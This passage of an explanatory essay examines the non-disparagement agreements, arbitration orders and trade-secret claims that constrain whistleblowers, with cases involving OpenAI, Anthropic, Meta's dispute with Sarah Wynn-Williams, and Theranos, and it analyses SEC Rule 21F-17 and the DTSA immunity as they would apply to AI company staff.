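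Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details. In the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. They might, but people with nothing alarming to report would have written a similar letter. An outsider could not tell whether the signatories were constrained or had nothing to add, and an NDA also makes it hard for an honest insider to prove that she has something to report.

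OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and pointed to its anonymous hotline, which it had opened in April 2024, before Piper's report.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had begun removing them on 1 June. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

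Severance gives a company much less power over a person than vested equity does. It is usually a few weeks' or months' pay, which the employee has not earned yet, and companies mostly offer it to people they dismiss. An engineer on $300,000 a year who turns down three months of severance to stay free to speak gives up $75,000, whereas Kokotajlo stood to lose $1.7 million he had already earned.

The secrecy was much the same, however. McCandlish first wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause. A former employee replied that their agreement explicitly barred any mention of its existence. McCandlish then said that Anthropic was not denying having offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that everyone could now talk about them. Anthropic would still honour mutual agreements, as OpenAI did. He made the statement only after a critic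 on the forum had brought up the agreements, six weeks after OpenAI's became news.

### After the release

Several people whom OpenAI had released from non-disparagement agreements later criticised it publicly. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the federal court hearing *Musk v. OpenAI* to accept a brief from them. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued to stop it from becoming an ordinary for-profit company. The twelve, who included Kokotajlo and three other signatories of the June letter, argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used this structure to recruit people like them.

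A brief like this would have been risky for anyone who had signed the old agreements. It criticised OpenAI in public and opposed a change that mattered to investors, so the company could have tried to use both the non-disparagement clause and the promise not to interfere with its investor relations. The brief didn't need to reveal secrets, because it concerned a public plan and what OpenAI had told its own recruits. This was the kind of criticism that the May release did most to free.

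OpenAI published a short policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and a much longer one in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) tells staff they may report concerns to outside authorities, including the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general, without notifying the company, and forbids retaliation against anyone who does so in good faith. It treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, which can go up to a board committee even if nobody has broken a law.

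Newspapers are not on the list of authorities, and the policy gives media leaks as an example of misconduct. An appendix notes that European Union law may protect someone who goes to the press in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI says its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. One reason it gives is that its technology affects US national security, the usual justification for classifying information.

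The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company staff, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new policy meets eight of them at least in part, and calls it the most comprehensive policy that any leading AI company has published. AIWI's main doubt is whether an employee could enforce the policy's promises. Most American technology companies can dismiss staff at will, and their contracts often state that company policies create no legal rights, so the ban on retaliation may add little to what the law already requires.

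AIWI also warns staff that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This does not prove that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because nearly all whistleblowers may go to their own company first.

### The complaint to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the sale of shares and other investments in the United States. On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, about a formal complaint they had recently filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter became public in mid-July. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists its four allegations:

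- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret the agreements that contained these terms.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

One whistleblower told the Washington Post that the contracts sent the message "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports.

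The general release that Vox published supports the last two allegations better than the first two. It let former staff give information to government agencies, so the first two must rest mainly on other agreements or earlier versions. Its waiver of money won by an agency is close to the fourth allegation, but the SEC pays rewards from its own fund, so OpenAI could have argued that the waiver did not cover those rewards.

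Former employees whom the May message released only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses had still signed waivers of whistleblower compensation. The letter therefore asked the SEC to require OpenAI to tell all current and former staff that the improper terms were void, and to fine the company even if it had already corrected them.

### Rule 21F-17

The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which dates from 2011. The rule forbids "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities law violation. Such actions include enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement.

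The rule can apply to OpenAI even though its shares do not trade on an exchange. The rule begins with the words "No person", and in securities law a person can be a private company. Private companies also sell securities to investors and to their own staff, and they commit fraud if they lie about something important to sell them. If OpenAI told investors that a model had passed a safety test it had failed, an employee who knew the truth might have a securities violation to report.

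The SEC also does not have to show that a contract silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement that witnesses signed in internal investigations, though it knew of nobody the statement had kept from reporting. This gives employees an advantage over private litigation, because the SEC can challenge the wording before an employee breaks the agreement and the company acts against her.

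In September 2023 the SEC fined D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund manager, $10 million. The firm's employment agreements barred staff from revealing confidential information, with no exception for reports to the SEC. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, about 400 departing employees also had to sign a release stating that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Like OpenAI, the firm used money to get signatures from departing employees. It had told staff in 2017 that they were free to speak to regulators, but that did not excuse the releases, which it did not correct until 2023.

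J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's brokerage business, paid $18 million in January 2024 over confidentiality agreements it had asked customers to sign if they received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. At least 362 customers signed. The agreements allowed them to answer the SEC's questions but not to approach the SEC themselves. The rule therefore evidently protects anyone with something to report, not only employees.

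The closest case to OpenAI's is that of Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company in Nebraska. Its separation agreements expressly allowed former staff to report to agencies but required them to give up any whistleblower reward. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects in a large case, and it treated the loss of this incentive as an obstacle to reporting. Monolith paid $225,000 in September 2023.

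Fines of this size would matter little to OpenAI. D. E. Shaw's fine came to about $25,000 for each person who signed its release. The SEC does not set penalties per signature, but at that rate a fine covering 500 former OpenAI employees would be $12.5 million, or about 0.2% of what staff received in the October 2025 share sale. The publicity and the duty to correct the contracts would probably matter more than the money.

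### Grassley's questions

Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for a decade, obtained a copy of the whistleblowers' letter. He wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024, after his staff had twice asked OpenAI for records. Grassley (2024) asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and requested copies of the new ones. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had granted it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. He requested answers by 15 August.

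The question about permission was the most useful of the three, because a list of requests would have shown that staff believed they needed the company's consent. An empty list would have been harder to interpret, since employees who want to report their employer to the government are unlikely to ask its permission first.

The same day, Altman wrote on X that in May OpenAI had voided its non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity. He answered part of the first question and neither of the other two. Grassley could not easily force a fuller reply, because Democrats controlled the committee on which he was the senior Republican. He later sponsored a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

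The SEC investigates in private and seldom announces that it has closed an investigation, so the public usually learns the outcome of a complaint only if the agency brings a case.

### What the rule does not protect

Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law, but many warnings about AI concern other matters. Suppose the tester's company releases the model despite the failed safety test and doesn't tell investors about the failure. This may be reckless, but she has no securities violation to report unless the silence misled investors about something important.

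Her protection also depends on whom she tells. AIWI points out that, under the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Digital Realty v. Somers*, the main federal law for SEC whistleblowers does not protect employees from retaliation if they have reported only inside the company. An employee who follows OpenAI's advice to report internally first may lack that protection until she has also gone to the SEC. If she gives the test result to a newspaper, the rule does not stop OpenAI from suing her for breaking her NDA, even if the danger she describes is real.

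## Meta's arbitration order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

OpenAI says it never carried out its threat to cancel vested equity, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, did enforce a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 it obtained an arbitration order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director who had written *Careless People*, a critical memoir of her time there. Most public information about the arbitration comes from papers her lawyers filed in federal court in June 2026, so it is largely her side's account.

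### The severance agreement

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked on Facebook's public policy team from 2011 until the company fired her in August 2017. She alleges that her supervisor, Joel Kaplan, sexually harassed her, and that Facebook fired her before she could give evidence to an internal investigation. Meta says it fired her for poor performance and "toxic behavior", and that the investigation concluded that her allegations were unfounded.

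Some press reports, such as *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026), say Wynn-Williams signed the non-disparagement clause when she joined. According to her *Complaint* (2026), she signed it after her dismissal, as part of a severance agreement. This helps Meta because severance, unlike the vested equity in OpenAI's exit papers, gives the employee something new in return for her silence. Meta puts the payment at $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

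Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the clause as forbidding "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta and its officers. This is broader than OpenAI's clause, which covered only remarks "reasonably calculated" to harm its reputation. An exception let her give good-faith opinions about Meta in her later work, provided they were not disparaging. Meta also promised not to disparage her. Any dispute about the agreement had to go to arbitration. Like OpenAI's former staff, she gave up any money that a government agency might win on her behalf.

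Wynn-Williams argues that she signed the agreement under duress. She alleges that she had paid over $300,000 of approved business expenses herself, including hotel rooms for Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and could claim them back only if she signed. She says Meta never repaid them. Health insurance for her and her two young children also depended on her signature, while she was still dealing with complications from childbirth. Duress is hard to prove for a senior employee who accepted a large payment and challenged the agreement years later. The expenses are her best evidence because California requires employers to repay necessary business expenses. If her account is right, part of what Meta offered her was money it already owed.

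### The emergency arbitration

On 6 March 2025, five days before publication, Meta wrote to the book's publisher, Macmillan, and its imprint Flatiron Books. Meta warned that the book might contain false statements, asked to review it before its release, and threatened a defamation claim. To win that claim, Meta would have had to show that the statements were false.

The next day Meta filed for emergency arbitration instead, relying on the non-disparagement clause, under which truth is no defence. It named the publishers as well as Wynn-Williams and asked for an order stopping the book altogether.

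Emergency arbitration lets a party seek a temporary decision before anyone has appointed the arbitrator for the full case. The American Arbitration Association handled the dispute. Under its usual emergency procedure, it appoints an emergency arbitrator within one business day of the request, who then has two business days to set a timetable.

The hearing took place on 11 March, the day the book came out, and Wynn-Williams did not attend. Her lawyers say Meta sent the notice only to an email address from her 2017 staff contact card, which she had not used for years. To deliver the order, Meta used her current email address and sent a process server to her home in London.

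The arbitrator issued the interim award on Wednesday 12 March, five days after Meta's request. It ordered Wynn-Williams, her lawyers and anyone she controlled not to:

- make disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments about Meta;
- promote *Careless People*, "on a book tour or otherwise";
- publish or distribute the book further, as far as she could control this;
- repeat or amplify her earlier critical comments, as far as she could control this.

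She also had to retract her earlier critical comments. According to her lawyers, the arbitrator found only that Meta would probably win its contract claim and that it would suffer immediate and irreparable loss without an order. He did not find that anything in the book was false, and the ban applied whether or not it was true.

The order did not stop the book. An arbitrator has authority only over parties who consent to arbitration, and Wynn-Williams had agreed to it but her publishers had not. Macmillan could therefore go on printing and advertising the book without her.

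Andy Stone, Meta's communications director, posted the award on X, where he had already said that Wynn-Williams had made false accusations. Her lawyers argue that this broke Meta's promise not to disparage her. Meta could reply that she had broken the agreement first by writing the book. The award bound only her side, so neither she nor her lawyers could answer him in public.

On 18 March Wynn-Williams asked for the award to be lifted. The same arbitrator refused on 31 March. He suggested that she could not discuss her allegations with American or European legislators even informally, because the legislators might repeat them in public.

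### What Meta gained by avoiding court

Arbitration's advantage goes beyond speed, since judges can also act within days. A temporary order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side generally expires after 14 days, and the judge can extend it only once for the same period unless the other side agrees to more. Wynn-Williams has been bound by the interim award for almost 21 months. American judges also very rarely ban speech before a trial, and the losing side can appeal such a ban.

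The full case has moved much more slowly than the emergency one, and a company that already has a temporary order against a critic has little reason to hurry. The association appointed an arbitrator for the full case in May 2025, and he scheduled the main hearing for October 2026, 19 months after Meta's request.

Arbitration is more private than a court case. Outsiders could learn the details of Meta's arbitration with Wynn-Williams mainly because Meta published the award and she later went to court.

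An arbitrator cannot enforce an order, so if someone disobeys, the company has to ask a court to do it. Wynn-Williams lives in the United Kingdom, which, like most countries, has joined a 1958 convention under which its courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. A court may refuse if the losing side had no proper notice of the case, so the old email address could help her in an English court, although she has since taken part in the arbitration. A court may also refuse if the award offends local public policy, and lawyers disagree on whether the convention covers temporary orders. Meta could more easily reach any money she is owed in the United States, such as royalties from her American publisher.

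### What each breach could cost

Meta is asking for liquidated damages of $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause. Sixteen breaches would cost Wynn-Williams $800,000, more than the entire $780,000 payment. If Meta also still owes her $300,000 in expenses, she is only $480,000 better off for signing, and ten breaches would cost her more than that.

The total depends on what counts as one breach. An interview with five critical remarks might cost her $50,000 or $250,000. If a memoir contains 100 critical passages, Meta could treat it as one breach or as 100, which would total $5 million. Doctorow (2026), in *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers*, puts Meta's demand at $111 million, equivalent to 2,220 breaches at $50,000 each. The actual number of breaches behind that figure may be much smaller, because Meta also wants compensation for its losses, punitive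 damages and her earnings from book sales linked to the breaches.

Liquidated damages discourage a person from continuing to speak even after she has made her main allegations public, whereas a clawback can take only the equity she holds. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million when he refused OpenAI's exit papers, but if OpenAI had cancelled his units, he could have kept criticising the company without losing any more equity. Under Meta's agreement, Wynn-Williams risks another $50,000 each time she speaks. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Meta will collect, and one more interview is worth $20,000 to her. The expected cost is $25,000, so she would decline the interview, and she would decline the next one for the same reason.

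Wynn-Williams might persuade an arbitrator or a judge to reject the $50,000 sum. Under California law, an amount fixed in advance generally stands unless the person who owes it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. A flat $50,000 for both a passing remark and a bestselling book looks more like a penalty than an estimate of harm. Meta could answer that reputational harm is hard to measure and that a bestseller may have cost it far more than $50,000, which is a good argument about the book but a poor one about a remark at a small conference.

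### Testimony, sales and a silent appearance

On 9 April 2025, nine days after the arbitrator refused to lift the award, Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee about Meta's foreign dealings and what it had told Congress. Private contracts generally cannot stop a person from testifying to Congress. She had also complained to the SEC in April 2024 and to the Department of Justice in March 2025. Senators from both parties opened investigations into the issues her book raised.

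*Careless People* reached number one on the New York Times bestseller list, which Wynn-Williams's lawyers attribute partly to the publicity around Meta's attempt to stop the book. The order failed to keep information from the public, since anyone could buy the book.

The order kept Wynn-Williams from explaining or defending her book. Emily Maitlis, a British journalist, recorded Wynn-Williams's first broadcast interview in March 2025, which was also her last about the book. Maitlis (2026) recalls in *Emily Maitlis's diary* that when Wynn-Williams later shared a prize for the freedom to publish, she returned to the studio but could not discuss what the prize was for.

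Wynn-Williams kept speaking at conferences about subjects such as artificial intelligence and digital warfare, after warning the organisers that she could not mention Meta or the book. In March 2026 Meta applied for penalties over several of these appearances. It wanted its legal fees, her income from the events and $1,500 for each alleged violation of the award. These sums would come on top of the $50,000 for each breach of the agreement.

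The arbitrator in the full case indicated on 12 March that she could speak about her areas of expertise. On 22 April, according to Wynn-Williams, he took the stricter view that she violated the award whenever she chose to appear at an event where she knew, or should have known, that her book would be on sale and that her presence would probably encourage people to buy it. Her lawyers asked how this applied to the Hay Festival, a book festival in Wales where she was due to speak. He replied that the question involved too many factual details for him to answer, and that she should do what she thought appropriate.

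She asked the festival not to sell the book in connection with her appearance. Then, in May 2026, she sat silently on stage between the journalist Carole Cadwalladr and the legal scholar Tim Wu while they talked, according to the writer Margaret Heffernan in *Silence is Punishment*. The audience gave her a standing ovation, and newspapers covered the event widely.

On 12 June Meta asked for penalties over this appearance too, citing press reports that sales of the book had risen afterwards. Meta has an argument, since authors go to book festivals partly to sell books and can do so without speaking. Heffernan had gone to the event hoping to hear about *Careless People*. But the sales rose largely because people heard that Wynn-Williams could not speak. If her silence can count as promotion, she can hardly appear in public at all, which is a much wider restriction than she agreed to in 2017.

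Wynn-Williams also alleges that Meta has put her under surveillance. She says that one of its lawyers attended at least one of her talks to look for breaches, that the company has catalogued her appearances, and that it asked the arbitrator to make her disclose future ones. Companies often collect evidence at public events during a legal dispute, so "surveillance" is a strong word for attending a talk. Requiring her to tell Meta about every appearance in advance would be more intrusive.

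She has also lost work because of the order. She earns part of her living from talks, and her lawyers say organisers and clients have cut back or withdrawn invitations. She turned down a gala in Los Angeles held partly in her honour, because the organisers planned to give every guest a copy of her book.

### The federal lawsuit

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a California federal court on 25 June 2026 (see also Law360, *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*). She asked the judge to cancel the interim award and stop the arbitration while the court considered her other claims.

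Wynn-Williams argues that the award is an unconstitutional prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before anyone has decided whether the speech is unlawful. The First Amendment makes such orders very hard to justify, but it limits the government, and Meta is a private company. Her lawyers answer that the award binds her only because a court can enforce it, and that court enforcement is an act of the state. They rely on *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the US Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing private agreements not to sell homes to Black buyers.

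In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), a source sued two newspapers that had named him after promising him anonymity. The Supreme Court agreed that enforcing the promise in court involved the state, which helps Wynn-Williams, but held that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from paying damages for breaking it. Meta can similarly argue that Wynn-Williams restricted her own speech by contract. Her best reply is that the source in *Cohen* wanted money for a broken promise, whereas Meta obtained an open-ended ban on future speech. If a judge accepts this distinction, the ban could be struck down, but Meta could still demand $50,000 per breach.

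Her lawyers accept that people can give up free speech rights by contract, but only if clear evidence shows that they did so knowingly and voluntarily. No tribunal has decided whether she did. Her lawyers also point out that the award goes further than the agreement. Her 2017 promise covered only her own disparaging remarks and made an exception for some professional opinions. The award's ban on promotion has no such exception and covers remarks that do not disparage anyone. This is probably her strongest point, because even a valid waiver covers only what she agreed to.

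Wynn-Williams's agreement adopted rules under which an arbitrator can grant only what a court could have granted. Her lawyers argue that if no court could have issued this ban, the arbitrator exceeded his powers, which is one of the few grounds on which federal law lets judges cancel an award. They cite *Comedy Club v. Improv West* (2009), in which a federal appeals court cancelled parts of an arbitrator's order that bound outsiders and restricted competition too broadly. But judges usually uphold an award despite a serious legal mistake if the arbitrator was interpreting the contract, so she has to persuade the court that he had no authority to issue the ban.

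The third argument relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid arbitration agreements they signed before the dispute arose. A judge must decide whether the law applies, even if the contract gives that decision to an arbitrator. The alleged harassment took place before she signed in 2017, so Meta can argue that the dispute already existed by then. Her lawyers reply that a dispute begins when one side makes a claim and the other resists, which happened here in March 2025. They also have to show that the case "relates to" harassment. The book describes the alleged harassment, but much of the book is about other matters, such as Meta's efforts to enter China.

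Winning on this point would move the case into open court but would not by itself cancel her promise not to disparage Meta. A second law from 2022, the Speak Out Act, makes some non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in court, but again only in harassment disputes. A safety tester at an AI company who had no harassment to report could not use either law to talk about a failed test.

Wynn-Williams's last argument for stopping the arbitration is that Meta must keep its public promises. In November 2018 the company announced that it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims. Courts can hold a company to a clear promise if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result, and Wynn-Williams says she spoke out partly because of Meta's promise. But Meta promised to let employees take their own harassment claims to court, and this arbitration is over Meta's claim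 against her for disparagement.

Her lawyers also cite a statement Meta sent its shareholders in 2022. In one place they describe it as a promise never to enforce non-disparagement clauses, but in their more detailed summary they limit it to clauses that prevent people from discussing unlawful conduct at work. The narrower promise might protect her account of harassment, but not her criticism of Meta's lawful business decisions. OpenAI's message that it "does not intend to enforce" its agreements was broader, and former staff still doubted whether they could rely on it.

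The complaint also includes a claim under federal labour law, which protects ordinary workers but not supervisors. Wynn-Williams's title of director suggests she was a supervisor, but her lawyers stress that she could not hire staff or approve budgets using her "independent judgment", a phrase from the legal test for who is a supervisor. If they succeed, AI company employees with senior titles could also be protected.

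Meta replied at a hearing in August 2026 that Wynn-Williams had taken the $780,000 and agreed to settle such disputes by arbitration, according to Law360. This is a strong answer to the claim that she should not have to arbitrate at all, but a weaker defense of the ban itself, since agreeing to arbitrate doesn't mean agreeing to whatever an arbitrator orders. Meta requested the order and has since asked for penalties under it, though it has told reporters that the order was the arbitrator's decision.

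No ruling from the August hearing had become public by early December 2026, nor had any result from the arbitration hearing planned for October. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*, published on 2 December, describes the order as still in force. Meta still disputes the book and calls her lawsuit a ploy to sell more copies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

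### The Orwell lecture

On 26 November 2026 Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell lecture in London to nearly 1,000 people. She did not discuss her own case, but she compared agreements like hers to the memory hole in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the slot into which officials drop inconvenient documents to be burned. She said no Ministry of Truth is necessary because "an employment contract will do". The memory hole comparison is inexact because her book is still on sale.

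She argued that the public depends on AI companies' staff for warnings about the technology, while the industry uses contracts to buy those employees' silence. The British government had just announced limits on NDAs that cover up harassment and other mistreatment at work. She welcomed the limits but asked for a wider ban that would also apply to existing agreements.

In a Guardian essay the next day, which Wilkins quotes, she wrote that she rehearses sentences before saying them, worries about which word will bring the next legal letter, and often starts to say something and stops. She is suing Meta over this harm, so she has a reason to emphasise it, but she had also given up a paid chance to speak at Hay because she feared Meta would use anything she said against her.

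## Trade-secret claims against employees, from Theranos to the AI companies

Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams rests on a severance agreement she signed. A company does not need such an agreement to bring a trade-secret claim, because an employee's duty to keep the company's secrets usually begins when she starts work.

### What the company has to prove

Companies bring these claims under state law or, since May 2016, under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA). In a federal case, the company first has to show that the information was a trade secret. It must have taken reasonable steps to protect the information, which passwords and confidentiality agreements help show. The information must also be valuable because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means. Source code and training data can meet this test, but Beck Reed Riden's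 *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that some confidential information about AI systems does not, because people in the field already know it or could readily work it out.

The tester's failed safety test is a borderline case. A competitor might save money by learning that a certain training method produces an unsafe model, and some courts have treated knowledge of what does not work as a trade secret. But if publication would hurt the company only because customers would think less of it, it will be harder for the company to show that the result has the kind of value trade-secret law requires. A bare statement that the model failed is also harder to protect than a full report on how the model works and how the staff tested it.

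Next, the company has to prove misappropriation, which includes acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, and disclosing one in breach of a duty to protect it. The tester acquired the result properly, by reading it as part of her job, but she may still misappropriate it by publishing it. Her duty to protect it normally comes from the confidentiality agreement she signed on joining, though the employment relationship can create one without a contract.

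If the company wins, the judge can order the employee to stop and award damages for the company's loss and for anything she gained. If she acted wilfully and maliciously, the judge can add up to twice that amount and make her pay the company's legal fees. A $1 million loss could cost her $3 million plus fees, although someone who spoke out of concern for public safety has a good defence against a charge of malice. If the company sued in bad faith, it may have to pay her fees instead. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of property before she knows about the case.

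The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 adds criminal penalties. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine per count, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, carries up to 15 years and a $5 million fine.

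These crimes are poorly suited to prosecuting someone for a public warning. For the lesser offence, prosecutors must prove that the person meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A tester who gave her result to a newspaper without payment would have a strong defence. A prosecutor could reply that newspapers profit from good stories, but that would stretch a law against industrial theft.

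### The threats at Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its own devices could run only a small number of tests, and were often unreliable. Tyler Shultz joined the company in 2013. His grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on its board. Erika Cheung joined the laboratory soon afterwards, just out of university. Both saw devices fail quality checks and colleagues discard inconvenient results.

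In March 2014 Shultz wrote under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulator. He asked about proficiency testing, in which a laboratory analyses samples whose correct values the regulator knows. An official replied that the practices he described were a form of cheating. In April he sent his concerns to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, and received a scornful answer from her deputy, Sunny Balwani. Shultz and Cheung both left that month.

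They later spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. In spring 2015 Shultz went to his grandfather's house to talk about the problem and found two Theranos lawyers waiting upstairs. By his account, they handed him a restraining order, a notice to appear in court and a letter accusing him of revealing trade secrets. Over the next months the lawyers pressed him to sign a statement naming the newspaper's other sources. Carreyrou writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that they threatened to bankrupt Shultz's family if he did not. Shultz refused to name anyone, and later told the Journal that "fraud is not a trade secret".

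Theranos never sued Tyler Shultz, but the Journal reported in 2016 that his parents had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers and had talked about selling their house. That is over four times the invented $100,000 used for C, the cost of a defence, in the first section's model. The money went on legal advice and months of negotiation, which have to be paid for before a judge looks at the claim, and many 24-year-olds' parents could not have afforded it.

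Cheung had no relative on the board. In June 2015 a man waiting outside her new workplace gave her a letter from the firm of David Boies, one of America's best-known trial lawyers. It accused her of disclosing trade secrets and threatened a lawsuit unless she agreed to an interview. The envelope was addressed to a colleague's home where she was staying. Hardly anyone knew she was there, so she concluded that someone had followed her.

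That September she wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived within days. The Journal published its first article in October, and in January 2016 the agency announced that problems in the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos later voided two years of results from its own devices. In 2022 juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud.

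The threats failed partly because Carreyrou had several sources, so silencing one would not have ended his investigation. Cheung also did not have to prove her allegations herself. She only had to tell the agency where to look, because it could enter the laboratory and check its records. As of late 2026, Congress has given no agency a comparable power over AI developers, so a tester would have to supply more of the evidence herself, disclosing more of her company's secrets.

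Theranos is also an unrepresentative case. People know about the letters to Shultz and Cheung because both kept speaking out after receiving them. An employee who says nothing more after such a letter gives newspapers nothing to report.

### The immunity for whistleblowers

The DTSA, which became law a year after these threats, gave whistleblowers some protection against trade-secret claims. Senators Leahy and Grassley proposed the immunity, and Grassley later questioned OpenAI about its contracts. The immunity, now in section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code, protects individuals from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law, but only if a disclosure meets all of the section's conditions. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* gives the wording.

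The employee must make the disclosure in confidence. If she sends her report to an agency and posts a copy online, the immunity covers only her disclosure to the agency.

She must disclose the secret to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer. Including lawyers is useful in practice because an employee often cannot tell whether what she has seen is illegal. She can show a lawyer the documents before deciding whether to report anything.

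The employee's purpose must be solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Because the violation only has to be suspected, she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. But if she also keeps the documents to strengthen her position in severance talks, or as material for a book, the company can argue that reporting or investigating was not her sole purpose.

The law also lets people use trade secrets in court documents filed under seal, which the public cannot read. An employee who sues over retaliation can give the secrets to her lawyer and use them in the case on the same condition. This could help someone like the engineer in Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, who sued in California in June 2026, alleging that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok.

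Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer to a company policy that does. An employer that omits this notice cannot recover the additional damages or legal fees from that employee, as PolicyRisk explains. In the $1 million example, the employee would owe $1 million instead of $3 million plus fees. The penalty is mild for a company that mainly wants to keep her quiet, because it can still sue.

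Like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, the immunity does not cover a disclosure to a journalist or a warning about a danger that involves no violation of law. Shultz's message to New York and Cheung's letter to the federal agency would probably have qualified, but their conversations with Carreyrou would not. The immunity covers disclosing a secret but not obtaining it illegally, and the text in Lexaris gives "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means" as an example of what it does not excuse. Because the immunity applies only to trade-secret law, a company can still try to sue the employee for breach of contract, though judges often refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reports a crime to the authorities.

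### Why the immunity may not end a lawsuit early

Timothy Loftus was a director at the insurance company Unum. In September 2016 the company's lawyers interviewed him during an internal inquiry into how it handled claims. Security cameras then recorded him carrying documents out of the office outside working hours. He passed them to his own lawyer and would not return them, and Unum sued him for misappropriating trade secrets.

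In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case against Loftus, who argued that he had given the documents to a lawyer to report illegal conduct. The judge treated immunity for such disclosures as a defence that Loftus had to support with facts. The record did not yet show what the documents contained or whether he might use them for anything else, and he had not filed a complaint of his own. The judge also ordered him to hand over the documents.

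The ruling follows from how American courts handle requests for early dismissal. The judge generally assumes that the facts in the company's complaint are true and does not weigh the defendant's evidence. Unum could therefore describe Loftus leaving with its documents and omit his reasons. The immunity depended on his purpose, which he could establish only later, after both sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses.

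In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017), Peter Menell, the legal scholar whose proposal led to the immunity, criticised the decision. He argued that Congress wanted employees to be able to consult a lawyer safely, which they cannot do if they first have to defend a lawsuit. His argument is persuasive on the purpose of the law, but the judge faced a difficulty, because anyone who takes documents to a competitor could also leave a copy with a lawyer.

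Some later defendants have done better. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a company's federal trade-secret claim against a former employee who had given its documents to her lawyer while suing it for discrimination. In *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021), a judge in Ohio dismissed trade-secret claims against a consultant who had given an energy company's documents to his lawyer and the SEC. The judges could already see where the documents had gone and why. An employee in Loftus's position, who has seen a lawyer but not yet reported anything, is more exposed to such claims, although this is when she most needs advice.

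### xAI and Xuechen Li

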